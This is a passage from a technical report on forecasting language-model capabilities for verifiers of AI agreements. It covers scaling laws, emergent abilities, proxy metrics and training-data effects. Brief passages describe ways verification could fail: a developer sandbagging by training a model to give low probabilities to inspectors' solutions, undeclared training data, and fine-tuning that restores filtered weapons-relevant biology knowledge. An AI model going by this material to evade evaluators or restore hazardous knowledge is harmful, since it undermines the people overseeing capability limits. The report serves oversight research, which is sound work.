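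NeuNeu is a neural network with 19.5 million parameters that runs in seconds on a laptop. It was trained on data from 144 public training runs (six model sizes on each of 24 datasets), including each model's scores on 66 classification tasks. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 tokens of text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

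NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points of the usual S-shaped fit. The comparison favoured the S-shaped fit, because the researchers gave it the true loss at each later point in the run. NeuNeu also generalised better to models of up to 12 billion parameters from families outside its training data, including one with a different architecture. On these models, the S-shaped fit had about four times the error it had on familiar runs. For 13 tasks absent from its training data, NeuNeu's forecasts were still better than S-shaped curves fitted to those tasks.

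About 90% of the improvement came from the flexible network and the history of scores, and about 10% from the token probabilities. A verifier would therefore benefit most from early test scores, which a developer may not have recorded for the abilities an agreement covers. If the developer kept the early checkpoints, the verifier could ask to test those instead. This would still be direct testing, but the developer may be more willing to share a weaker model.

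NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, which most earlier methods do not. Its 80% range contained the true score 77.6% of the time. If the misses fall equally on both sides, about 11% of scores are above the top of the range. A verifier who tolerates only a 1% risk that the true score is above the limit would need a much higher limit, which the network does not currently produce. The forecasts also cover at most a fivefold increase in compute, from 20% of a run to its end.

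### Testing a model on expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when they are in the text it is given. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this behaviour to compare models that otherwise have little in common. They feed a written solution through the model and record, at each token, the probability it gives to every possible next token. The model generates nothing, so one pass over the text is enough.

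They use these probabilities to calculate ten quantities, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses. They average each quantity over the text in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is unsure. This gives 80 scores, which they call proxy metrics, and they use a simple ranking method to learn how to combine them.

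The team tested the approach on 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using six hard benchmarks that included competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They fitted the ranking method on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. Post-training probably explains part of that low figure, because it changes both what a model can do and how well it predicts web text.

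These correlations measure only whether the models are ranked in the right order. A verifier who must decide whether a model is above a fixed limit also needs to know its score, and would have to infer it from other models whose scores are known. The 0.81 may also be slightly inflated, since each ranking included models that the method had learned from on other benchmarks. The choice of metric matters a great deal. The best single metric that the team could select without seeing the test benchmarks reached only 0.54, and no metric was best in every case.

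Patel and colleagues also forecast scores within a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. They fitted curves to checkpoints up to step 80,000 and used them to predict ten benchmark scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

A verifier can't get proxy metrics from a conventional training record, because someone has to run the model to calculate them. A developer could do this at each checkpoint and include the metrics in the record, but the verifier would need a way to authenticate them. Running the model only to read text is safer than a normal test, because the model can't execute code or attack the inspectors' systems, and the calculation could take place inside the developer's facility with only the metrics leaving it. A developer might still sandbag by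 training the model to give low probabilities to solutions in the inspectors' format.

For the hard benchmarks, three strong AI models wrote the "expert" solutions. Patel and colleagues say human experts could write them instead, but their experiments did not test this. The difference matters to a verifier who has no AI as strong as the one under inspection.

### Tasks that do not scale predictably

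Most of these studies chose well-known benchmarks on which models were likely to improve steadily. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common steady improvement is, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. After they transformed the loss in a standard way, scores followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%).

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five types. On some, scores fell as the loss improved. On others, scores rose and fell, varied too much for a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The last type is the most dangerous for a verifier, because small models' scores don't indicate how a larger model will score. A score that falls and later recovers could mislead a verifier in the same way. Tasks with noisy scores or no trend are less likely to mislead, because the verifier can see that the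 forecast has little support.

By contrast, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had reached an optimistic conclusion from the same models in the earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and could predict a large model's average error over many tasks from experiments that used 20 times less compute. The two findings are compatible because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel in an average. If the prediction errors for 16 tasks were independent and equal in size, the typical error of their average would be a quarter as large. An agreement on one dangerous skill could not benefit from this averaging.

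The 39% figure also depends on the experimental setup. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project, three tasks showed different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean line in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but showed a clearer trend in the other. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with larger models or a better test format. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better techniques might overcome.

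### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Loss falls smoothly with scale, but a test score that depends on the same probabilities may not improve smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a multiple-choice score is calculated and measures where in the calculation predictability is lost.

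The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written next. This is the task loss with the sign reversed, for a single question. The next stage turns the logarithm into an ordinary probability, which doesn't affect the order of the models. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

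p_options(correct) = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the listed options)

Finally, the tester marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability and wrong otherwise.

The difficulty starts with the rescaling, which brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct one of four options. The model is right if it splits the other 60% equally, giving each wrong option 20%, but wrong if it puts all 60% on one wrong option. On a four-option question, the correct option's probability determines whether the model is right only when that probability is above 50%, which guarantees a right answer, or below 25%, which guarantees a wrong one.

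Better prediction of the correct answer can even turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in this invented example.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.010, 0.010, 0.005 | 0.060, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Correct option's share after rescaling | 44% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

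A larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer fits a question, which can raise the probability of both the correct option and a tempting wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but that for any given probability of the correct option, those of the wrong ones vary by many orders of magnitude.

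The study measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks, calculating the correlation between training compute and the result for each question. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start of the calculation. After the rescaling, only 40% did, and the share fell further when answers were scored simply as right or wrong. Giving partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options did not restore the correlation lost in the rescaling.

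The errors don't necessarily cancel over a whole benchmark either. When a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the result changes only if one of them has a probability close to the correct answer's, and a change on one question may not be offset by an opposite change on another. To predict accuracy properly, a researcher would have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible but did not attempt it.

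This account fits the two-step method well. The first step works because the task loss in a model ladder depends only on correct answers, which makes it smooth. The second step relies on the assumption that wrong options behave in the large model much as they did in the small ones. The account does not extend to tasks where the model writes its own answer, because there are no listed options to compare.

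### Where the predictions hold

The table gives errors in percentage points on seven benchmarks. The column for Hu and colleagues averages over many runs. The last two columns come from a single run of OLMo-3, so individual figures in them may be partly due to chance.

| Benchmark | Krajewski and colleagues: compute, up to 6.7 times | Hu and colleagues: NeuNeu, up to 5 times | Patel and colleagues: proxy metrics, 18 times | Patel and colleagues: loss, 18 times |
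|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| BoolQ | – | 5.3 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| MMLU | – | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

A method's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The loss-based forecast was almost exact on ARC-Easy but missed by 13 points on ARC-Challenge, although both contain school science questions. BoolQ scores were hard to predict with every method tested on them. A verifier who had checked a method on several familiar benchmarks would still not know how accurate it would be on a new one.

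How far the predictions extrapolate also matters. The most accurate results cover less than a 20-fold increase in compute, and the models are small by current standards. The largest model in the Apple study used about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/85 of the estimated compute for Kimi K2. The larger of Bhagia's two models used about an eighth as much as K2.

The more accurate forecasts all also depend on keeping the training recipe fixed. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but mathematics and code scores fell to around chance. A verifier who knew only the compute could not have told these models apart. NeuNeu depends less on a fixed recipe, but it does so by using each new model's own early test scores.

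An upper limit also needs a margin above the forecast. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and the verifier accepts a 1% risk that the true score exceeds the limit, an average error of 2 points requires a margin of about 6 points, which might be acceptable. An average error of 6.9 points, as model ladders had on the four harder tasks, requires about 20 points. A cautious verifier would have to use the wider margin for any untried task, and even that margin assumes that the developer used the declared recipe and that the score doesn't jump.

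### How far these tasks are from dangerous abilities

Almost all the evidence here comes from short questions with known answers, while an agreement might limit a model's ability to break into defended computer networks or to help someone build a weapon. In the Apple study, the models had to write out solutions on GSM8K and two tests of short programs, and GSM8K had the largest error of the twelve benchmarks. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, and Patel and colleagues did not test agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions toward a goal.

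A small error in predicting how often a model succeeds at each step becomes a large error in predicting how often it completes a long task. If a task has 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. A forecast that was wrong by half a percentage point per step would be wrong by 24 points for the whole task. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which weakens this effect but gives the verifier another ability to predict.

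Small models also tend to score zero on such tasks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead gives small models varying amounts of help with each question. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without any, and the paper uses this pattern to predict how larger models will do unaided. A law fitted only to the same small models' unaided scores gave predictions that were too high. The paper mentions anticipating dangerous capabilities as one use. A verifier would still need to know how to help, which for a task like breaking into a network means knowing much of the solution.

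Proxy metrics similarly require someone to write expert solutions, and a detailed solution to a weapons problem would be dangerous to keep. They also measure how closely a model follows one specific solution. A model that approaches the task differently might match the expert's text poorly and still succeed, so a low score would not set an upper limit on the model's ability.

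## Abilities that appear abruptly

On some tasks, scores stay near chance over a wide range of scales and then rise sharply, which researchers call emergence. They disagree about how much of the sharpness is real and how much comes from the scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness as contested. If the scoring hides a gradual improvement, a verifier could measure that improvement instead, but a real jump might come without warning.

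### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at about 10²³ FLOP, so a verifier who applied one family's threshold to the other would have been off by a factor of about five.

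Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing when shown a single example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored above chance without that change. An expert with GPT-3's complete training record could have concluded, for a plausible technical reason, that more compute wouldn't help.

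Wei and colleagues note that better data might lower these thresholds. They also found that some ways of using a model help only above a certain scale. Asking LaMDA to write out its intermediate reasoning improved its answers to mathematics problems only at around 10²³ FLOP, so a verifier who tried the technique on smaller models would have dismissed it.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so that p, the probability of getting one token right, rises smoothly. If an answer is L tokens long and the tester accepts it only when every token is right, then

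Accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The same arithmetic applies to a task in which several steps must all succeed, as in this ten-step example.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
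| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 65% is a large improvement, but the model still almost never completes the task. The same 15-point gain from 80% to 95% raises its completion rate from 11% to 60%. The values in the last column fall linearly throughout.

A test with few attempts makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and a tester would need around 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

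Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked both effects on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match with a target answer and ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. The researchers could test a different metric only on LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and its jumps disappeared when they scored its probabilities directly. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the jumps in other models would disappear under a different metric.

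Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even while scores were near chance. But they pointed out that several of their examples are multiple-choice, so there are no partly correct answers for the scoring to miss. They also noted that they could not predict from the falling loss when the score would start to rise.

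### Loss thresholds

Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). They compared the models' scores on twelve benchmarks with their pre-training loss. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss.

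On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. The researchers write this as

Score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls.

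They then replaced accuracy on the two sets of exam questions with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold was still there. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better). A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

While the models' loss was above the threshold, their Brier scores improved but were no better than 0.75. The models may just have been growing less confident in wrong guesses. So a smooth improvement in Brier score, like the one that replaced LaMDA's jumps, doesn't prove that a model is gradually learning the task.

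A known threshold gives a verifier something close to an upper limit on a model's abilities. If a model shares this recipe and its loss is above 2.2, it should score at chance on MMLU when given an ordinary prompt. However, someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, which had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens, all stayed near chance on the four benchmarks, so their scores didn't show where the threshold was. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this data and tokenizer.

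Lourie and colleagues, citing this study among others in October 2026, conclude that carefully chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained hundreds that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

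At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The proportion of models that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model per size would see a jump wherever one model failed and the next larger one happened to succeed. In a similar experiment on counting, the same recipe produced an abrupt curve with one random seed and a nearly straight one with another.

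The team found a similar split in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They reset part of the model to random values and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near 0% because the model had not learned the answer format, while others scored 25% (chance level) or more. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better.

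The split was still visible in the runs' loss on MMLU answers, but their training loss showed only ordinary variation around a single peak. A verifier could not have told from the training loss curve which runs had learned the answer format. However, these runs started from a partly reset model, which is not the same as training one from scratch, and a tester could work around a problem with the answer format.

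*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) reports the same kind of variation in Pythia, a public family of models trained from scratch. It compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

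Within a single run of 143,000 steps, the probability of the right answer jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Copying the new patterns for up to 16 of the model's attention heads into the checkpoint before the jump gave that checkpoint most of the ability. It had lacked only a few components, although an ordinary test would have shown almost none of the ability.

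These are small models and simple tasks, and the variation shrank as the models grew. Still, a verifier who trains one small model at each size could easily miss an ability. If 30% of seeds succeed at some size, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the ability, and the verifier would need nine runs to bring that chance below 5%. A developer can train many models and keep the best. If an ability appears in only 5% of runs, a developer who trains 20 models has a 64% chance of getting it at least once, though 20 full training runs of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

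### Breaks that smaller models do not reveal

A more flexible formula can describe a jump after it has happened. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a curve made of several power laws joined by breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is an error rate or loss, x is the scale and a is the lowest value that y can reach. The break occurs at x = d, the constant c₁ determines how much steeper the curve becomes, and a smaller f makes the break sharper.

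Suppose that c₁ = 2 and f = 0.1. At a scale of d/2, the last factor is 0.9998, so the break changes y by at most 0.02%. At 2d, the factor is 0.25, so the part of the error above a is only a quarter of what the earlier trend predicts. A verifier whose largest run stopped at d/2 would need almost perfect measurements to predict the break.

Caballero and colleagues tested this by training very small models on four-digit addition with different amounts of data, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds for each amount. The break came at about 415 training examples. Their formula extrapolated accurately only when fitted to runs that included at least 720 examples. When they simulated the data without noise, they still needed points up to 415, about where the break occurs. The formula had this limit even though it gave the best extrapolations of the five they compared on 75% of language tasks.

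Lourie, Hu and Cho found regular scaling on only 39% of tasks. They describe emergence as a structural break, where the function that fits one part of the curve doesn't apply to the rest. In that case, a good fit to small models is no evidence that the trend will continue in larger ones.

### Foreseeing a jump by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for information that ordinary test scores leave out. They fine-tuned models that still scored near chance on a task and found that this moved the jump to weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. They described the pattern with

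Score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the chance score, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They fitted the constants to many fine-tuned models. To estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning, they then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

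The team fitted the formula to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, which scored near chance on all four test tasks. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and each predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful prediction. On MMLU, they could do so with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

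Predictions made with weaker checkpoints failed, some of them badly. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones also failed, though it only just missed the 0.1 tolerance. That tolerance is generous, because according to Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its level at 10²² FLOP takes about five times as much compute, more than the longest successful lead. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but a verifier could not assume this for a new task.

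Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which even Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to test the prediction.

The method suits a weaker verifier because it doesn't require a model as strong as the one under inspection. The verifier does need weaker checkpoints to fine-tune and training examples for the task. Examples of a dangerous skill would be hazardous to collect. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The threshold can also shift with the pre-training data. Two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data began to improve on MMLU at different losses, even when the researchers measured both losses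 on the same text.

Their result also makes upper limits based on ordinary prompting less reliable. If fine-tuning moves the jump to weaker models, a model that fails when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning on a modest set of examples. A verifier setting an upper limit should therefore use the point at which fine-tuned models begin to succeed.

### Setting an upper limit near a jump

Suppose a small model fails a ten-step task 1,000 times in a row. A verifier can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 0.3%. If the steps are equally hard and independent, this bound only implies that the model succeeds at each step less than 56% of the time. A larger model could reach 80% per step without a sudden change in its abilities, and would then complete the task 11% of the time.

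Scoring each step separately would give earlier warning, but the verifier has to know what the steps are and which of them matters most. Averaging the scores can hide a step that the model almost always fails. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 1% of the time at the tenth, its average is 89%. With an 89% success rate at every step, it would have a 32% chance of completing the whole task, but its actual chance is 0.9%. If the next model learns the tenth step as well as the others, the average rises by only 10 points, while success at the whole task rises to 90%. Before any model has completed the task, a verifier may not know which step is preventing success.

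The harm may also depend on getting the whole task right. A weapon design with one fatal error may not work at all, whereas a translation that is 90% correct is still useful. For tasks like weapon design, better partial scores would be a warning of the danger but not a measure of it. Snell and colleagues note that the measure policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if someone can fail and try again, because ten independent attempts at 11% give a 69% chance of at least one success.

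Some jumps are easier to predict than one developer's models suggest. Ruan and colleagues found that performance on certain emergent tasks was predictable from the scores of many model families. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a verifier has less evidence and could safely approve only models slightly beyond those already tested. Snell and colleagues could predict an ability at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, and that was on a familiar benchmark with plenty of examples for fine-tuning. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which failed at Word in Context, so predicting 4.3 times ahead from GPT-3 would not have been enough to foresee that PaLM would succeed.

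## How the training data changes the prediction

Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different kinds of text if their training data differs. A model trained mostly on textbooks might predict exam answers well and casual conversation badly, while one trained on forum posts might do the opposite. This may be why Snell and colleagues' two OpenLLaMA series began to improve on MMLU at different losses.

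### Equal loss, unequal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured which features of training affect the link between loss and ability. They used over 6,000 checkpoints from models with different data, architectures, tokenizers, sizes and training settings. For each one, they compared the loss on general text with the task loss on several benchmarks. The two were related by

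L_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

When the training data stayed the same, the checkpoints fell on nearly the same curve. Model size and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and changing the tokenizer usually made little. Replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also made little difference. Changing the data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from one corpus shifted it slightly.

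The table compares models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a more general one.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Task loss on MMLU | Task loss on HellaSwag | Average task loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
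| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions. The one trained on C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations. Even for models trained on the same corpus, text loss predicts task loss only approximately. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a slightly higher text loss than the Llama model trained on it, but a lower task loss.

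Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). When they compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several tasks with either arrangement. They warn that the correspondence breaks when the data changes. Unusual training methods may also break it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which gradually adding layers during training produced a markedly different relationship.

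A verifier with access to the training data could therefore train small models on it, using any common architecture, and find the curve for that data. The verifier could then use the curve to estimate the task loss from the developer's measured loss. This would avoid one problem with predicting loss from compute, because a secret improvement to the architecture or optimizer would already have lowered the measured loss.

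A verifier who sees the loss but not the data can't infer the average task loss. A loss of 3.58 is compatible with an average task loss of 4.04, 4.78 or another value, depending on the corpus. To set an upper limit on capability, the verifier would have to assume that the developer used the best possible data for the dangerous task, and perhaps nobody knows how good that data could be.

### How the choice of test text can reverse a comparison

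Measuring every model's loss on the same text makes the losses comparable, but the result still depends on which text the verifier chooses. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on the C4 corpus with models trained on RedPajama. They measured each model's loss on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages, then plotted each set of losses against scores on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage.

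At the same loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA than models trained on C4, but at the same loss on code, the C4 models scored higher. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when compared by loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when compared by loss on code.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of source code and C4 contains very little. If a model trained on C4 predicts code as well as one trained on RedPajama, it is probably stronger in other respects, so it does better on a test unrelated to code. A verifier could guard against this by measuring loss on several texts, including some close to the skill the agreement covers.

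### Predicting the effect of a data mixture

Developers usually combine many sources, and they use data-mixing laws to predict how the proportions will affect the loss. A common form is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ × rⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on text of type i, rⱼ is the share of the training data that comes from source j, and the other symbols are constants fitted to small runs with different mixtures. If source j helps the model to predict text of type i, tᵢⱼ is negative.

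In an invented example with one relevant source, c = 0.8, k = 1.2 and t = −5. Raising that source's share from 5% to 20% lowers the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but raising it further to 50% lowers the loss only to 0.90. A verifier could use such a law to check a declared mixture. If a model predicted virology papers much better than the law implies for its declared share of virology, the developer might have left data out of the declaration.

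The constants apply to one model size and one length of training, so the verifier would also have to extrapolate them to the large model. The law can't predict the effect of a data source that was missing from the small runs.

### Ranking datasets with small models

A developer choosing between datasets only needs to know which one will produce the better model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small training runs can predict this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds for each combination. The corpora differed in source, deduplication method and strictness of quality filtering. Each full training run used 100 tokens per parameter.

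The researchers ranked the corpora by the small models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked the order of each pair against the results at 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% as much compute, put roughly 80% of pairs in the right order. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. Some benchmarks were much harder to predict than others. Small models could rank the corpora on ARC-Easy with very little compute, but on BoolQ even checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs were of little use until late in training.

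For some benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer was a better predictor than accuracy. Using it made over 80% of pairs predictable on MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the large model's compute. Patel and colleagues improved on these rankings with proxy metrics that matched direct evaluation of small models while using about 10,000 times less compute.

A high share of correct pairs can hide a serious mistake. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) points out that a ranking of 25 corpora could put the worst one first and still order 92% of the pairs correctly, because only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. None of DataDecide's smaller models ordered more than 89% of the pairs correctly. A ranking that put the best corpus last could also score 92%, and a verifier who relied on it would mistake the most capable model for the least capable.

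The 1-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 corpora all used the same amount of compute, but their average scores covered a range of 7.6 percentage points. A forecast based only on size and compute would give them all the same score, and would be wrong by at least 3.8 points for at least one of them. All 25 corpora were general-purpose, so a developer who chose data to build one particular skill could probably produce a larger difference on a test of that skill.

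### Practice on the kind of task tested

Some training data raises a score by making the model familiar with the test. Developers often include questions and answers in the same style as popular benchmarks, a practice called training on the test task. This can be done without using the actual test questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that familiarity with the format explains much of the difference in scores between models.

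If two models have the same training compute but only one was trained on millions of exam questions, that one may score higher on exams without being more capable in the subject. A verifier who fitted a scaling law to models without this training would underestimate the score of a model that had it. One remedy is to train every model on the same practice questions before testing it.

O'Brien and colleagues took two of their own models, one of which had much less biology in its training data, and trained both on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology relevant to weapons. The score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% for the model with ordinary data and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the other. The gap between them barely changed, so it reflected a difference in knowledge more than in familiarity with the format. The gains were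 probably small because both models had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and questions, so a model without that practice might gain much more.

### Whether missing data can prove inability

A verifier might conclude that a model can't help with a subject if the developer kept it out of the training data. The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested how far this holds. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They used a language model to compile 6,178 technical terms from papers on potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept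 about half of them.

WMDP-Bio gives four options per question, so guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. The researchers therefore excluded questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 34–35%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

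The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for all 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pre-training had consistently failed within several hundred. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.06% as much data as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much fine-tuning. They expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but a state could easily afford that.

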